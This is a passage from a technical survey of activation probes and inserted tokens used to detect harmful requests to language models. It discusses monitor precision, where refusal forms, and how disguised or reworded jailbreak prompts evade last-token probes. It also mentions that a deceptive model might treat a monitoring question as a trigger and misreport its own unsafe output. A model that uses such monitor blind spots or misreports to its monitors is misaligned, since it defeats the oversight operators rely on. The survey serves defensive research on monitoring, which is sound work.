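A probe that passes all these tests can still be a poor monitor when harm is rare. The hypothetical monitor described earlier catches 95 percent of harmful requests and flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In a million requests, of which one in a thousand is harmful, it raises 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is

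950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 0.087

or about 9 percent. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095 percent, roughly a tenth of its original value.

A monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends heavily on how common harm is in the test data. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict misconduct, assumes that 8 percent of cases are malicious. At that rate, the same hypothetical monitor would have a precision of about 89 percent. No model evaluated in *PreAct-Bench* reached 70 percent precision while catching at least three quarters of the malicious cases.

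The AUC doesn't change with the frequency of harm, so it can make a weak monitor look strong. If harmful and harmless scores follow two bell curves of equal width, detecting 95 percent of harm with 1 percent false positives requires an AUC of about 0.998. Fomin measured an AUC of 0.912 on left-out datasets. With that AUC and the same false-positive rate, a monitor would catch only about 340 of the thousand harmful requests in the example, and about 3 percent of its flags would be right.

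A second monitor can help if it makes different mistakes. If one with the same error rates, but errors independent of the first monitor's, rechecked every flag in the original example, about 900 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so precision would rise to 90 percent. But if both monitors respond to the same alarming words, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms. Karne found a similar overlap in missed harm, with 15 of 21 pairs of monitors missing the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

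## Probes at chat-format tokens and appended instructions

Researchers have probed template tokens much more thoroughly than alarm tokens. Like alarm tokens, template tokens are the same in every text, but nobody trained them to signal harm. If a probe can still detect harm from them, alarm training may add little. An alarm token could also easily rely on surface cues if such a probe does.

### Where a chat model decides to refuse

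A model usually starts refusing with its first word, often "Sorry". It computes that word's probability from the hidden state at the last template token of the prompt, so whatever makes the model refuse or comply has to reach that position.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, studied this in six open chat models. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length in tokens and measured how the last position of the prompt distributed its attention. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute attention separately. For each head, the shift towards a region R of the prompt is

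δ_R = α_R(harmful) − α_R(harmless)

where α_R is the total attention weight on that region, averaged over the requests. When the request was harmful, some heads moved their attention from the user's instruction to the template tokens after it.

A large attention weight doesn't prove that a model uses what it finds, so Leong and colleagues added a causal test. They ran a model on a harmful request, replaced what it had computed in one region with what it computes there for a harmless request, and measured the effect as

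P(comply | harmful request, R swapped) − P(comply | harmful request)

Swapping the template region raised the chance of compliance more than swapping the instruction did. The models therefore decide largely from information they have already collected at the template tokens. This information need not be about harm, because the swap also carries over the harmless request's topic. (Leong and colleagues call the reliance on template tokens a shortcut. They mean that the decision depends too heavily on one region of the prompt, which is not quite the sense of a misleading feature in the training data.)

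Refusing a request is also different from judging it harmful. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* compares hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token. When a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, harm and refusal go together, so these cases can't be used to tell them apart. The paper uses them only to define two clusters of hidden states. It then checks which cluster the hidden state is closer to when the model mistakenly answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

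At the end of the instruction, the model's hidden states clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model had accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last template token, they clustered instead by whether the model was about to refuse. According to the slides for *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the directions for harm and refusal in Llama 2 were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. Deleting the marker that closes the user's turn could stop the model from refusing.

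By this account, the last template token is poorly suited to detecting harm, since a prompt that persuades the model to comply would lower the signal there. The researchers instead built a detector from the hidden states at the end of the instruction. On prompts that had persuaded the model Qwen2 to comply, it was 75 percent accurate, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

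Unlike a template token, the last token of an instruction varies. It may be a full stop, a question mark or an ordinary word, and its hidden state also encodes which token it is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the token that ended the instruction explained how far a prompt lay along the harm direction. If harmful requests in a dataset tend to end without punctuation and harmless ones with a full stop, a "harm direction" computed from them may mostly track punctuation. After the researchers corrected for the final token, models trained by the same recipe still ranked prompts similarly, with a correlation of 0.74, so some signal remained, though it could reflect something other than harm.

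### Inserting the header in the middle of an answer

A template token removes the punctuation problem, and it doesn't have to be at the end of the prompt. *Any-Depth Alignment* inserts the assistant's header at intervals during an answer. The software does this on a temporary copy of the conversation and discards the copy after each check, so the answer continues unchanged if nothing is wrong.

One version of the method lets the model write up to 20 tokens after the header and stops the answer if those tokens contain a refusal. The other applies a linear probe to the header's hidden state. Since the model has already processed the earlier text, the probe takes about 25 milliseconds even 10,000 tokens into an answer, compared with almost half a second for a separate safety model.

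To train the probes, the researchers cut each answer off at 500 tokens and inserted the header every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 hidden states from 30,000 answers. On new answers from the same sources, the probes were more than 99.5 percent accurate in every model family tested. Probes that read the last token of the answer did clearly worse at every layer.

The researchers also tried inserting only a newline. In Llama 3.1 8B, this worked much worse than any special token from the header, or even the plain word "assistant". So a fixed input is not enough by itself, and refusal training seems to have given the header a role that a newline lacks. However, an unused special token would have been a closer match for an untrained alarm token, because a newline can occur anywhere in an ordinary answer, where the model just has to keep writing.

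In the main test, the researchers placed the opening of a long harmful answer in the model's turn. With 500 tokens in place, Gemma 2 9B on its own refused to continue in at most 1.3 percent of cases. The probe flagged 99.7 to 100 percent of cases across four sets of harmful requests. In nine models, detection stayed close to 100 percent up to 2,500 tokens, five times the length of the longest answer in the training data.

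The probe also had few false positives, flagging 0.4 percent of Gemma's answers to the harmless prompts in *XSTest*, which contain alarming words like "kill". Gemma refused 14 percent of the same prompts. A probe that reacted to those words would have flagged many more answers.

### Harm or the style of one writer

The harmful and harmless training texts came from different sources. According to the appendix of *Any-Depth Alignment*, the 22,000 harmless answers for training and validation came from two public collections, WildJailbreak and WildChat, while the 11,000 harmful ones came from a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The same kind of model wrote the long answers for the main test. All of its answers printed in the paper open with "Absolutely, here is" and promise a lot of detail.

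A probe could therefore score very well by recognising this one writer, and the test at greater lengths would not reveal it. The poor results for the newline and the last token of the answer don't rule this out, because if the header carries information from the preceding text, that information can include style as well as harm.

Tests with hostile prompts are better evidence because each model wrote its own answers in them. The table shows the share of attacks that got past each defence, averaged over four classes of attack on 50 harmful requests.

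| Model | No defence | Header inserted, model may refuse | Header inserted, probe reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

The probe works on text by five writers absent from its harmful training examples, so it can't depend only on the fine-tuned GPT's habits. It may still depend partly on a style that compliant answers share, such as an eager opening followed by numbered steps. An easy check would be to have the same fine-tuned GPT answer harmless questions and count how many answers the probe flags.

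The table also suggests that the probe doesn't simply detect a coming refusal. Ministral seldom refused after the header, so 60 percent of attacks still succeeded, but only 2 percent got past a probe at that header. The hidden state must therefore contain a usable signal even when no refusal follows, although the probe might be detecting a slight tendency towards refusal that is too weak to change the output.

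After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on the harmless Alpaca instructions, the original probe still flagged more than 99 percent of the prepared harmful answers in Gemma at a length of 100 tokens. The refusal rate of a version of Gemma trained to refuse partway through an answer fell from 90 to 10 percent at that length after only 50 steps. But fine-tuning made the probe in Gemma more vulnerable to attacks in which software rewrites the prompt in fluent language. The share of these attacks that got past the probe rose from 2 percent to between 34 and 50 percent, while in Llama 2 it stayed between 2 and 4 percent.

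The gap between Gemma's two results is consistent with the probe recognising the fine-tuned GPT's writing more easily than Gemma's own. Another explanation is that a model just trained on everyday instructions may have given more harmless answers, since the researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the probe raised no flag, even if the answer was harmless. Switching off the fine-tuned weights while reading the header reduced these misses to between 16 and 38 percent. But after 500 steps, it doubled the misses against automatically optimised text, from 18 to 36 percent.

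The researchers propose that future work train dedicated special tokens and compare them with the header. These would be alarm tokens, so the comparison would show whether alarm training adds anything to what the header provides.

### Reading the end of the prompt

Operators would usually prefer a warning before the model writes anything. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) studied probes at the last token of the prompt in three chat models. Doda trained the probes on plain harmful requests and harmless prompts, then tested them on harmful requests from the SorryBench collection, each presented both plainly and inside disguising text such as role play.

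| Prompts that the probe flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in disguise | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless *XSTest* prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

A lower threshold would catch more disguised requests but would also flag even more of the harmless prompts. The disguise caused the problem, even though the request itself was the same. New datasets alone didn't cause it, since the probes detected at least 96 percent of plain requests from two other collections.

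One possible explanation is that the probe is too simple. It first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with 64 rows, so it can't detect anything perpendicular to all of them. Increasing the number of rows to 1,024 raised detection of disguised requests from 72.2 to 78.0 percent in Llama, but lowered it from 63.6 to 55.7 percent in OLMo. Adding rows helps little if the training examples don't teach the probe to use the directions that matter for disguised requests.

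Doda also measured how much of a given direction d the probe can detect:

E(d) = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²

Here Π keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by the 64 rows. These models' hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction would score 64/4,096, or 1.6 percent, on average. The direction from the average harmless training prompt to the average harmful one scored between 9.0 and 12.6 percent, while the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average missed request scored only 2.4 to 3.5 percent. Within the space the probe can detect, the difference between caught and missed requests pointed in much the same direction as the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts, with cosines of 0.68 to 0.78.

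Doda interprets this as a "shortcut-like readout", which catches a disguised request only if its hidden state still resembles that of a plain one. Some of the pattern follows from the method, because the probe's own score determined which requests counted as missed, so those requests were bound to look harmless in the directions the probe detects. The drop in detection when the same requests are disguised is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the geometry is.

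The signal might still be present earlier in the prompt. Doda ran the same probe at every position and found an exact token match for the original request in 35 to 55 percent of the missed prompts. In all of these, the probe fired within the request. Its highest score there averaged 0.946 to 0.998, while its score at the last token averaged 0.121 to 0.174.

Using the probe's maximum score over all positions flagged 100 percent of both the disguised requests and the harmless *XSTest* prompts. With Llama, the *XSTest* prompts had an average maximum score of 0.998 and an average final score of 0.229, so a high score followed by a low one can also occur without hidden harm.

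Part of the reason is that the chance of a false flag grows with the number of tokens. If a probe wrongly flags 5 percent of positions, and its errors are independent, a harmless prompt of 50 tokens has a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of at least one false flag. The probe was also trained only on last tokens, so there is no reason to expect reliable scores at other positions. Its high scores at the harmful requests are therefore weak evidence that it detected harm there.

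A detector trained on whole sequences avoids both problems. Doda reduced each hidden state to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as switching between a few unobserved modes, in this case two, each with its own typical values. For a prompt with T positions and reduced hidden states z₁ to z_T, the score is

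s = (1/T) · [ log p_harmful(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z₁, …, z_T) ]

which is higher the better the harmful model fits compared with the harmless one. This detector flagged 97 to 98 percent of the disguised requests, including 90 to 94 percent of those that the last-token probe had missed. It flagged only 6 to 15 percent of the *XSTest* prompts.

The detector may be responding to the disguise rather than the request. None of the harmless prompts in the test were disguised, so a detector that reacted to strange framing would get the same results. Length could also contribute, since the disguise makes a prompt longer. The correlation between length and score within each set of prompts ranged from −0.03 to 0.48, which doesn't rule out an effect between sets. Putting harmless requests into the same disguises would test both explanations.

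### Before and after harmful text appears

The probe at the end of the prompt misses up to 36 percent of disguised requests, while the probe at the inserted header lets almost nothing through. These results are compatible because the two probes are applied after different text. By the time the software inserts a header, the model may have written hundreds of tokens of openly harmful instructions. At the end of a prompt there is only the request, which is worded to hide its purpose.

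*Any-Depth Alignment* includes evidence for this explanation. In its t-SNE plots of the header's hidden states, harmful and harmless conversations are mixed together directly after the prompt and separate as the answer grows longer. t-SNE compresses each hidden state to two numbers, so it can lose distinctions that a probe would find in the full state. The overlap suggests that harm is harder to read at the start, but it doesn't show that the information is missing.

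In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared prompts with answers more directly. In Llama 3.1 8B, they computed a harm direction and a refusal direction from prompts, and another pair from the first 32 tokens of answers. They then measured three classes of successful attacks along these directions.

| Class of attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals in the answer |
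|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Reworded request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weaker, but above harmless answers |

A harm probe applied at the end of the prompt would tend to miss the reworded and code-disguised requests, but one applied after the answer had begun could detect at least some of them. However, the harmful prompts came from one collection and the harmless ones from another, so the harm direction may include differences in topic and style. The refusal signal was also present for reworded requests that the model went on to answer, so that signal can't be enough on its own to make the model refuse.

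The choice of layer also affects what a probe detects. Chua and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27. The header probe reads layer 15 of the same model, where it may well detect a mixture of the two.

The header probe had a false positive rate of 0.4 percent in Gemma, compared with 23 to 36 percent for Doda's probes. Reading answers instead of prompts probably also explains much of this difference, since an answer about stopping a Python process shows clearly that the question was harmless. But the header probe also had far more training data, including harmless answers from WildJailbreak, a collection built around hostile prompts. Isolating the effect of position would require training both probes on the same conversations.

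The same consideration applies to where developers place an alarm token. It may help explain why Xhonneux and colleagues' red flag token worked better when its position could vary than when it could appear only in the first position.

### Asking the model to classify the text

An operator who needs an early warning can append a question to the text and probe the hidden state from which the model would begin its answer. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, call this prompted probing. Working at OpenAI, they tested it on a version of GPT-4o, using 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for restricted content such as harassment and violence. They followed each passage with a question, such as whether it contained violence, and an instruction to answer yes or no.

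The question improved the probe most when there were few labelled examples. It also helped when the test data differed from the training data. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English text and tested them on other languages, and also tested transfer between single messages and longer conversations. In all four comparisons, the prompted probe did at least as well on the new data as an ordinary last-token probe with similar accuracy on the original data.

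They suggest that the question makes the model collect information from the whole passage at the last token. The model's own yes-or-no answer was a strong detector, although probes with enough training data could beat it. Combining the answer with the probe's score worked no better than using the better of the two, so both probably use much the same information.

The question might help because it mentions the type of harm, because it asks for a classification, or because it adds text. David and Fomin separated these possibilities by appending different short texts to prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B. They trained a linear probe at the end of each text and ran leave-one-dataset-out tests on nine collections of malicious prompts. The table shows the average change in AUC, in hundredths, compared with adding nothing.

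| Added text | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| An instruction to classify the input by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| An instruction to classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| An instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

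In Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels A and B did about as well as the real ones, so the improvement in ranking in those models can't come from the word "malicious". David and Fomin conclude that the act of classifying matters, but this can't be the full explanation, because classifying by length made the Llama probe worse. They also don't claim that their probe reads harm itself. The probe still learns from labelled prompts, and making information easier to read out also makes it easier to learn any cue that correlates with the labels.

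The labels matter much more at the strict thresholds that operators need. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, the average detection rate in Llama was 31 percent with no added text, 22 percent with A and B, and 51 percent with the real labels. In Gemma the rates were 18, 35 and 42 percent, in the same order. Setups with similar AUCs can therefore have very different detection rates at a strict threshold. David and Fomin treat the sizes of these differences as rough, because detection at a single strict threshold varies a lot, but the real labels gave higher detection rates than A and B on all nine collections in both models.

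In Gemma, the added text seems to make the model represent different kinds of attack more similarly. David and Fomin computed a separate direction from harmless to malicious prompts for each collection. Without added text, these directions had an average cosine of 0.18, so a probe trained on some collections would be of limited use on another. With an instruction to classify, the average rose to 0.90. This can't explain the improvement in Llama, where a shared direction already worked well without added text, yet AUC rose slightly more than in Gemma.

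The benefit of classifying is also less distinct for probes that combine many positions, like those Kramár and colleagues studied for Gemini. Adding the fact about the ocean raised the AUC of one such probe in Gemma from 0.908 to 0.953, and adding the malicious and benign labels raised it to 0.954. An experimenter testing an alarm token at the end of a prompt should therefore compare it with irrelevant text, a meaningless classification and an untrained token, using the same kind of probe.

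Added text can reveal to the model that it is being checked, a risk that ordinary probes avoid. Tillman and Mossing warn that a model with an incentive to deceive might treat the monitoring question as a trigger and label its own unsafe output as safe. They think their results on false factual answers show that this was not yet a problem in GPT-4o, but they call for tests on models trained to deceive. An inserted header or alarm token could also become a trigger, even if the software later deletes it, because the model processes it before the probe reads the result.

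## What register, pause and gist tokens store

Researchers have added tokens to models for many reasons unrelated to harm. Registers give a model spare working space, pause tokens give it more computation before it answers, and gist tokens stand in for a long prompt. Nobody labels these tokens as harmful or harmless, so any information they hold is there because it helped the model with something else. This makes them a good test of whether an added token comes to hold readable information, and of what kind.

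### Blank patches that describe the whole picture

Registers come from image models. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small square patches and treats each one as a token. Many of these models also have a class token, an extra position whose final hidden state summarises the picture. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2 percent of patches in DINOv2, a large model, had hidden states with roughly ten times the usual norm, or length. Most of these patches lay in plain background, where a patch looks much like its neighbours.

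The researchers trained linear probes on both kinds of patch to see how their contents differed.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's own position | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| The main object, from 1,000 types | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| The model of an aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| The model of a car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

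The high-norm patches held less information about their own place in the picture and more about the whole picture. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to recognise redundant patches and reuse them as storage. They then trained models with registers, extra tokens that start from the same learned embedding for every picture and that the model discards at the end. The high norms disappeared from the patches. With registers, the score of a method that finds objects from DINOv2's patches rose from 35.3 to 55.4 percent on one test set.

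*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on more models and confirmed several of the main findings. It also found high-norm patches in small models, which the original study had not. In some models, a patch attracted a lot of attention without having an unusual norm.

A model can also use a register added after training. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high norms to a handful of neurons. They added a blank token to a trained model, copied each neuron's strongest activation to it, and set those neurons to zero at every other token. A probe could then identify the main object in a picture from the blank token's hidden state with 84.5 percent accuracy, compared with 83.1 percent for a register in a model trained with registers and 73.3 percent for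 a patch at the centre of the picture.

The blank token was untrained, so its information came from mechanisms the model already had. A probe might likewise read as much from an untrained reserved token as from an alarm token. The comparison is inexact because Jiang and colleagues also redirected neurons, and adding a token alone might have achieved much less.

### What a register holds besides the label

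A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains enough information to choose between some labels, but not what else the state contains. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained a network to reconstruct images from four registers alone. The reconstructions had some of the right colours and textures, but most of the objects and their arrangement were missing.

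They also trained a network that redraws a picture from its patches and registers. When they kept a picture's patches but used the registers from a recoloured copy, the average colour of the output moved towards the copy's. Registers from a different scene moved the output's brightness towards that scene's in 19 of 20 cases. This shows that the redrawing network uses the registers, but it was trained separately from the original model, so the experiment doesn't show how that model uses them.

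In *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied untrained registers like those of Jiang and colleagues. They found a moderate correlation between a property of the registers' hidden states and how much of a picture consists of smooth, large-scale variation. Both results suggest that registers store the overall look of a scene better than its details. In text, the nearest equivalent of overall look is probably tone, format and topic, and an alarm should not depend on those cues.

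A high norm is also a poor guide to how much information a token holds. Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026), in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, added registers to image-generating models and trained a probe on each register to identify what the picture showed. Accuracy was about 90 percent for some registers and 40 percent for others, but only about 2 percent for those with the highest norms. The informative registers had moderate norms, whereas in DINOv2 a probe recovered more information about the picture from high-norm patches than from ordinary ones.

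Starodubcev and colleagues also studied image generators that receive the type of object to draw as a row of extra tokens, each a copy of the same label. These tokens ended up behaving like registers. Some held broad information about the picture instead of only its label, and others had very high norms.

Most of the benefit came from having the extra positions. The researchers measured picture quality with FID, where lower scores are better. After 200 passes through the training data, their smallest model scored 7.39 with no extra tokens, 5.30 with plain registers and 4.71 with label tokens, so plain registers gave 78 percent of the improvement seen with label tokens. A developer who gives an alarm token a meaning therefore can't assume that the model will store that meaning in the token's hidden state.

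### Positions that absorb attention

It is tempting to look for a model's storage by checking where its attention goes, but attention can also go to a position that contributes nothing. In each attention head, the output at position i is

o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

where A_ij is the attention weight that position i gives to position j, and v_j is a "value" vector that the head computes from the hidden state at j. The weights have to add up to one, even when the head has nothing useful to add. A head can get around this by putting almost all of the weight on one position s whose value is close to zero. The output is then close to zero too, and the hidden state at i stays much as it was.

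A position that attracts attention from many others is called an attention sink. In language models, sinks are often early positions or special tokens. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a sink can silence a head only if its value is small. If at least a share 1 − ε of the attention goes to s, and the head's output is no longer than δ, then

‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + ε V) / (1 − ε)

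where V is the length of the longest value. With 95 percent of the attention on the sink and an output at most 1 percent as long as V, the sink's value can be at most about 6 percent as long as V.

If the sink's value vector is not small, the sink broadcasts information by sending nearly the same vector to every position that attends to it. Fesser and colleagues found both small-value sinks and broadcasting sinks in the largest DINOv2 model. Most sinks in its early and middle layers had values less than a fifth of the usual length, while many in later layers had values of ordinary length. In a version trained with registers, the registers became the main sinks, and most had small values.

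The researchers tested this by changing the values. Setting an empty sink's value to zero made little difference to the model's final hidden states, but giving it an ordinary value disrupted them. For a broadcasting sink, removing its contribution disrupted the hidden states.

If later words attend heavily to an alarm token, the token may be passing them information about harm, or it may be an attention sink with a value vector near zero. A near-zero value vector doesn't prove that the token's hidden state is empty, because each attention head computes values with its own matrix, which can discard information that a probe would find.

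### Extra positions for computation

In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) added copies of a special pause token after a question and ignored the language model's output until the last copy. The token itself contains no information about the question, but each copy gives the model more hidden states in which to process the question before it answers.

"Think Before You Speak" pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on text with pause tokens at random places, then fine-tuned it with 10 or 50 pauses after each question. The model did better than an ordinary one on eight of nine tasks. Its score rose by 18 percentage points on finding answers in a passage, but only from 7.5 to 8.5 percent on school maths problems. When the pauses appeared only in fine-tuning, about five tasks improved, by smaller amounts, and the rest stayed level or got worse. The model seemed to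 need a lot of training with pauses before it could use the extra positions.

Later work at Google DeepMind found that fine-tuning can be enough for a model to benefit from pauses. In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) put pauses after every token rather than only after a question. With three pauses per token, Gemma 3 4B's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 10.67 to 10.36. They suggest that the more regular placement may explain the difference from the earlier result.

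They also turned an unused vocabulary entry into a "don't know" token, which the model emits to ask for another step. This lowered perplexity further, to 10.13. With at most one extra step, the loss for a word is

− log[ (1 − d) t₁ + d t₂ ]

where d is the probability of the "don't know" token, and t₁ and t₂ are the probabilities of the correct word without and with the extra step. If t₁ is 0.3 and t₂ is 0.5, raising d from 0 to 1 lowers the loss from 1.20 to 0.69. If the extra step doesn't help, raising d gains nothing.

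The model learns when to emit this token without anyone labelling the difficult words. Emitting the red flag token does not improve the model's own predictions, so the token's meaning depends entirely on the labelled examples, including any accidental cues in them.

### Arithmetic over rows of dots

Some recent models benefit from meaningless text without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines how two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, use filler, such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer. Older models gained nothing from filler without special training. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small models to compute over dots, but the training had to include written examples of reasoning that the models could do in parallel.

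Brauer and colleagues chose questions that depend on an unstated intermediate value. For example, to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, a model has to recall 74 and 6 before it can answer 80. The models had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. The table shows their accuracy without and with filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | – |
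| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give one letter of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of simple equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The equations for Kimi were slightly easier. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, but scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question did not help. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained only four points on the letter task and nothing on addition. A later version of Kimi also benefited when it wrote the filler itself, so tokens that a model writes can be as useful for computation as tokens that someone inserts.

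The filler changed how information reached the answer. Adding it cut the share of DeepSeek's attention going from the answer position to the question from as much as 15.8 percent to 3 or 4 percent at the same layer. Between 13 and 18 percent went to the filler, which attended to the question.

The researchers examined the filler with the logit lens, which shows which words a hidden state already makes likely. In the problems with two facts, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrong, both numbers were still there but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

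### Moving hidden states between questions

The logit lens shows only that the numbers are present. To test whether the model uses them, Brauer and colleagues ran DeepSeek on two questions, a donor and a target. A language model stores the keys and values from earlier positions so that later positions can attend to them. The researchers replaced the stored keys and values at the target's dots with the donor's and left the target question itself unchanged.

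The task with one recalled fact used 500 pairs with the same given number but different facts. The donor's answer ranked about 96th among the target's possible next tokens before the transplant and, with 100 dots, about 11th after it. It became the model's answer in 13 percent of cases, and in 22 percent of those where the model had originally answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly.

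For the equations, where the model had to compute the intermediate value instead of recalling it, the donor's answer rose from about 236th place to 15th. The transplant changed 35 percent of the answers, but only 6 percent became the donor's answer. The dots clearly influence the model's answer, but they are not its only source, because the answer position can still attend to the original question. A transplant that conflicts with that question seems more likely to disrupt the model's answer than to replace it with the donor's.

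A further experiment tied the effect to particular dots. The researchers used pairs that differed only in the first of two facts. Transplanting all 53 filler positions moved the donor's answer up 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 where the logit lens had most often found the first number moved it up 65, and transplanting the other 41 moved it up only 12. This makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of the filler would have had the same effect.

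### Reading the values without knowing the answer

Someone monitoring a model would not know which number to look for, so Brauer and colleagues built a method that needs no labels. It applies the logit lens to every dot in the second half of the model's layers and subtracts each token's average probability over all the examples, to remove tokens that are always likely. It then adds up what remains and gives the top 50 tokens to another language model, which guesses what the first model was computing. The table gives the results for questions the models answered correctly, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 making the guesses.

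| Task | Model | Value among the top two decoded tokens | Value among the top two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recalled fact | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two recalled facts, both found | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two recalled facts, both found | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Recalled name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

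The recovery rate of 82 to 94 percent fell to about 1 percent when the researchers gave Claude the token list from a different question, so lucky guessing does not explain it. But Claude can infer some answers without seeing the correct numbers. When the researchers replaced the two correct numbers in each list with random ones, Claude still named both correct numbers in 39 percent of the DeepSeek examples. The lists also contain the names of elements, and Claude can use these to recall their atomic numbers, such as 5 for boron.

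Those names may be copied from the question, so finding them doesn't show that the model had recalled the numbers. The equations are stronger evidence because they contain no such hints. On the equations, Claude added almost nothing, and the value was already among the top two tokens 82 percent of the time.

The same problem would be worse for harm. If the tokens decoded from an alarm token included "bomb" and "fuse", Claude would probably guess that the text was dangerous, even if the hidden state held only the text's topic. Subtracting the average could also remove a real signal, because if an alarm token appeared only in harmful texts, the average would include any sign of harm they all shared.

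### The token before the pause

An inserted token can also change what the model stores next to it. In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (September 2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on synthetic maths problems with a pause token after each solution step. They then trained linear probes on the full stop just before the pause to predict a step's numerical result.

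| Model | Result of the current step | Result of the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 18.2% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuned without pauses | 13.3% | 6.2% |
| Fine-tuned with pauses, never trained to predict them | 28.2% | 10.4% |
| Fine-tuned with pauses and trained to predict them | 27.0% | 9.4% |

Kim and colleagues' explanation is that the full stop's hidden state normally has to predict the first word of the next step. When a pause comes in between, the pause's state makes that prediction instead, and the full stop's state can hold information that is useful later. The study did not probe the pause itself.

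The last row is closest to red flag training, in which the model also learns to predict the inserted token. It suggests that alarm training could make many kinds of information easier to read at the position before the alarm, simply because another token now follows it. If harm became easier to read there, an experimenter would need to train a second model with a meaningless token in the same places to find out whether the harm labels contributed to the change.

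Placement seems to matter for performance too. A larger Qwen model averaged 53.9 percent on five maths tests with pauses between steps, 49.7 percent with the same number of pauses at random places, and 51.4 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. But these averages are noisy, because about 2 points of the 2.5-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning come from one small competition set, where each problem is worth 2.5 points of the set's score.

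### Forcing a prompt through one token

A model can ignore register and pause tokens, but not gist tokens. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) placed a new token between an instruction, such as a request to translate into French, and the text it applied to. An attention mask stopped every later position from attending to the instruction but let it attend to the gist token, so any information from the instruction had to pass through that token. The red flag researchers borrowed this idea for their optional mask.

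Mu and colleagues compared the gist model with three others: one with access to the full instruction, one with no access to it, and one with access only to its most distinctive keyword. The table shows how closely each model's answers matched reference answers for instructions that were not in the training data, using LLaMA with 7 billion parameters.

| Instructions | Full instruction | One gist token | One keyword | No instruction |
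|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 48.1 | 46.6 | 34.0 | 31.4 |
| Written by people | 27.0 | 23.9 | 16.5 | 14.4 |

The share of the instruction's benefit that survives compression is

(gist − none) / (full − none)

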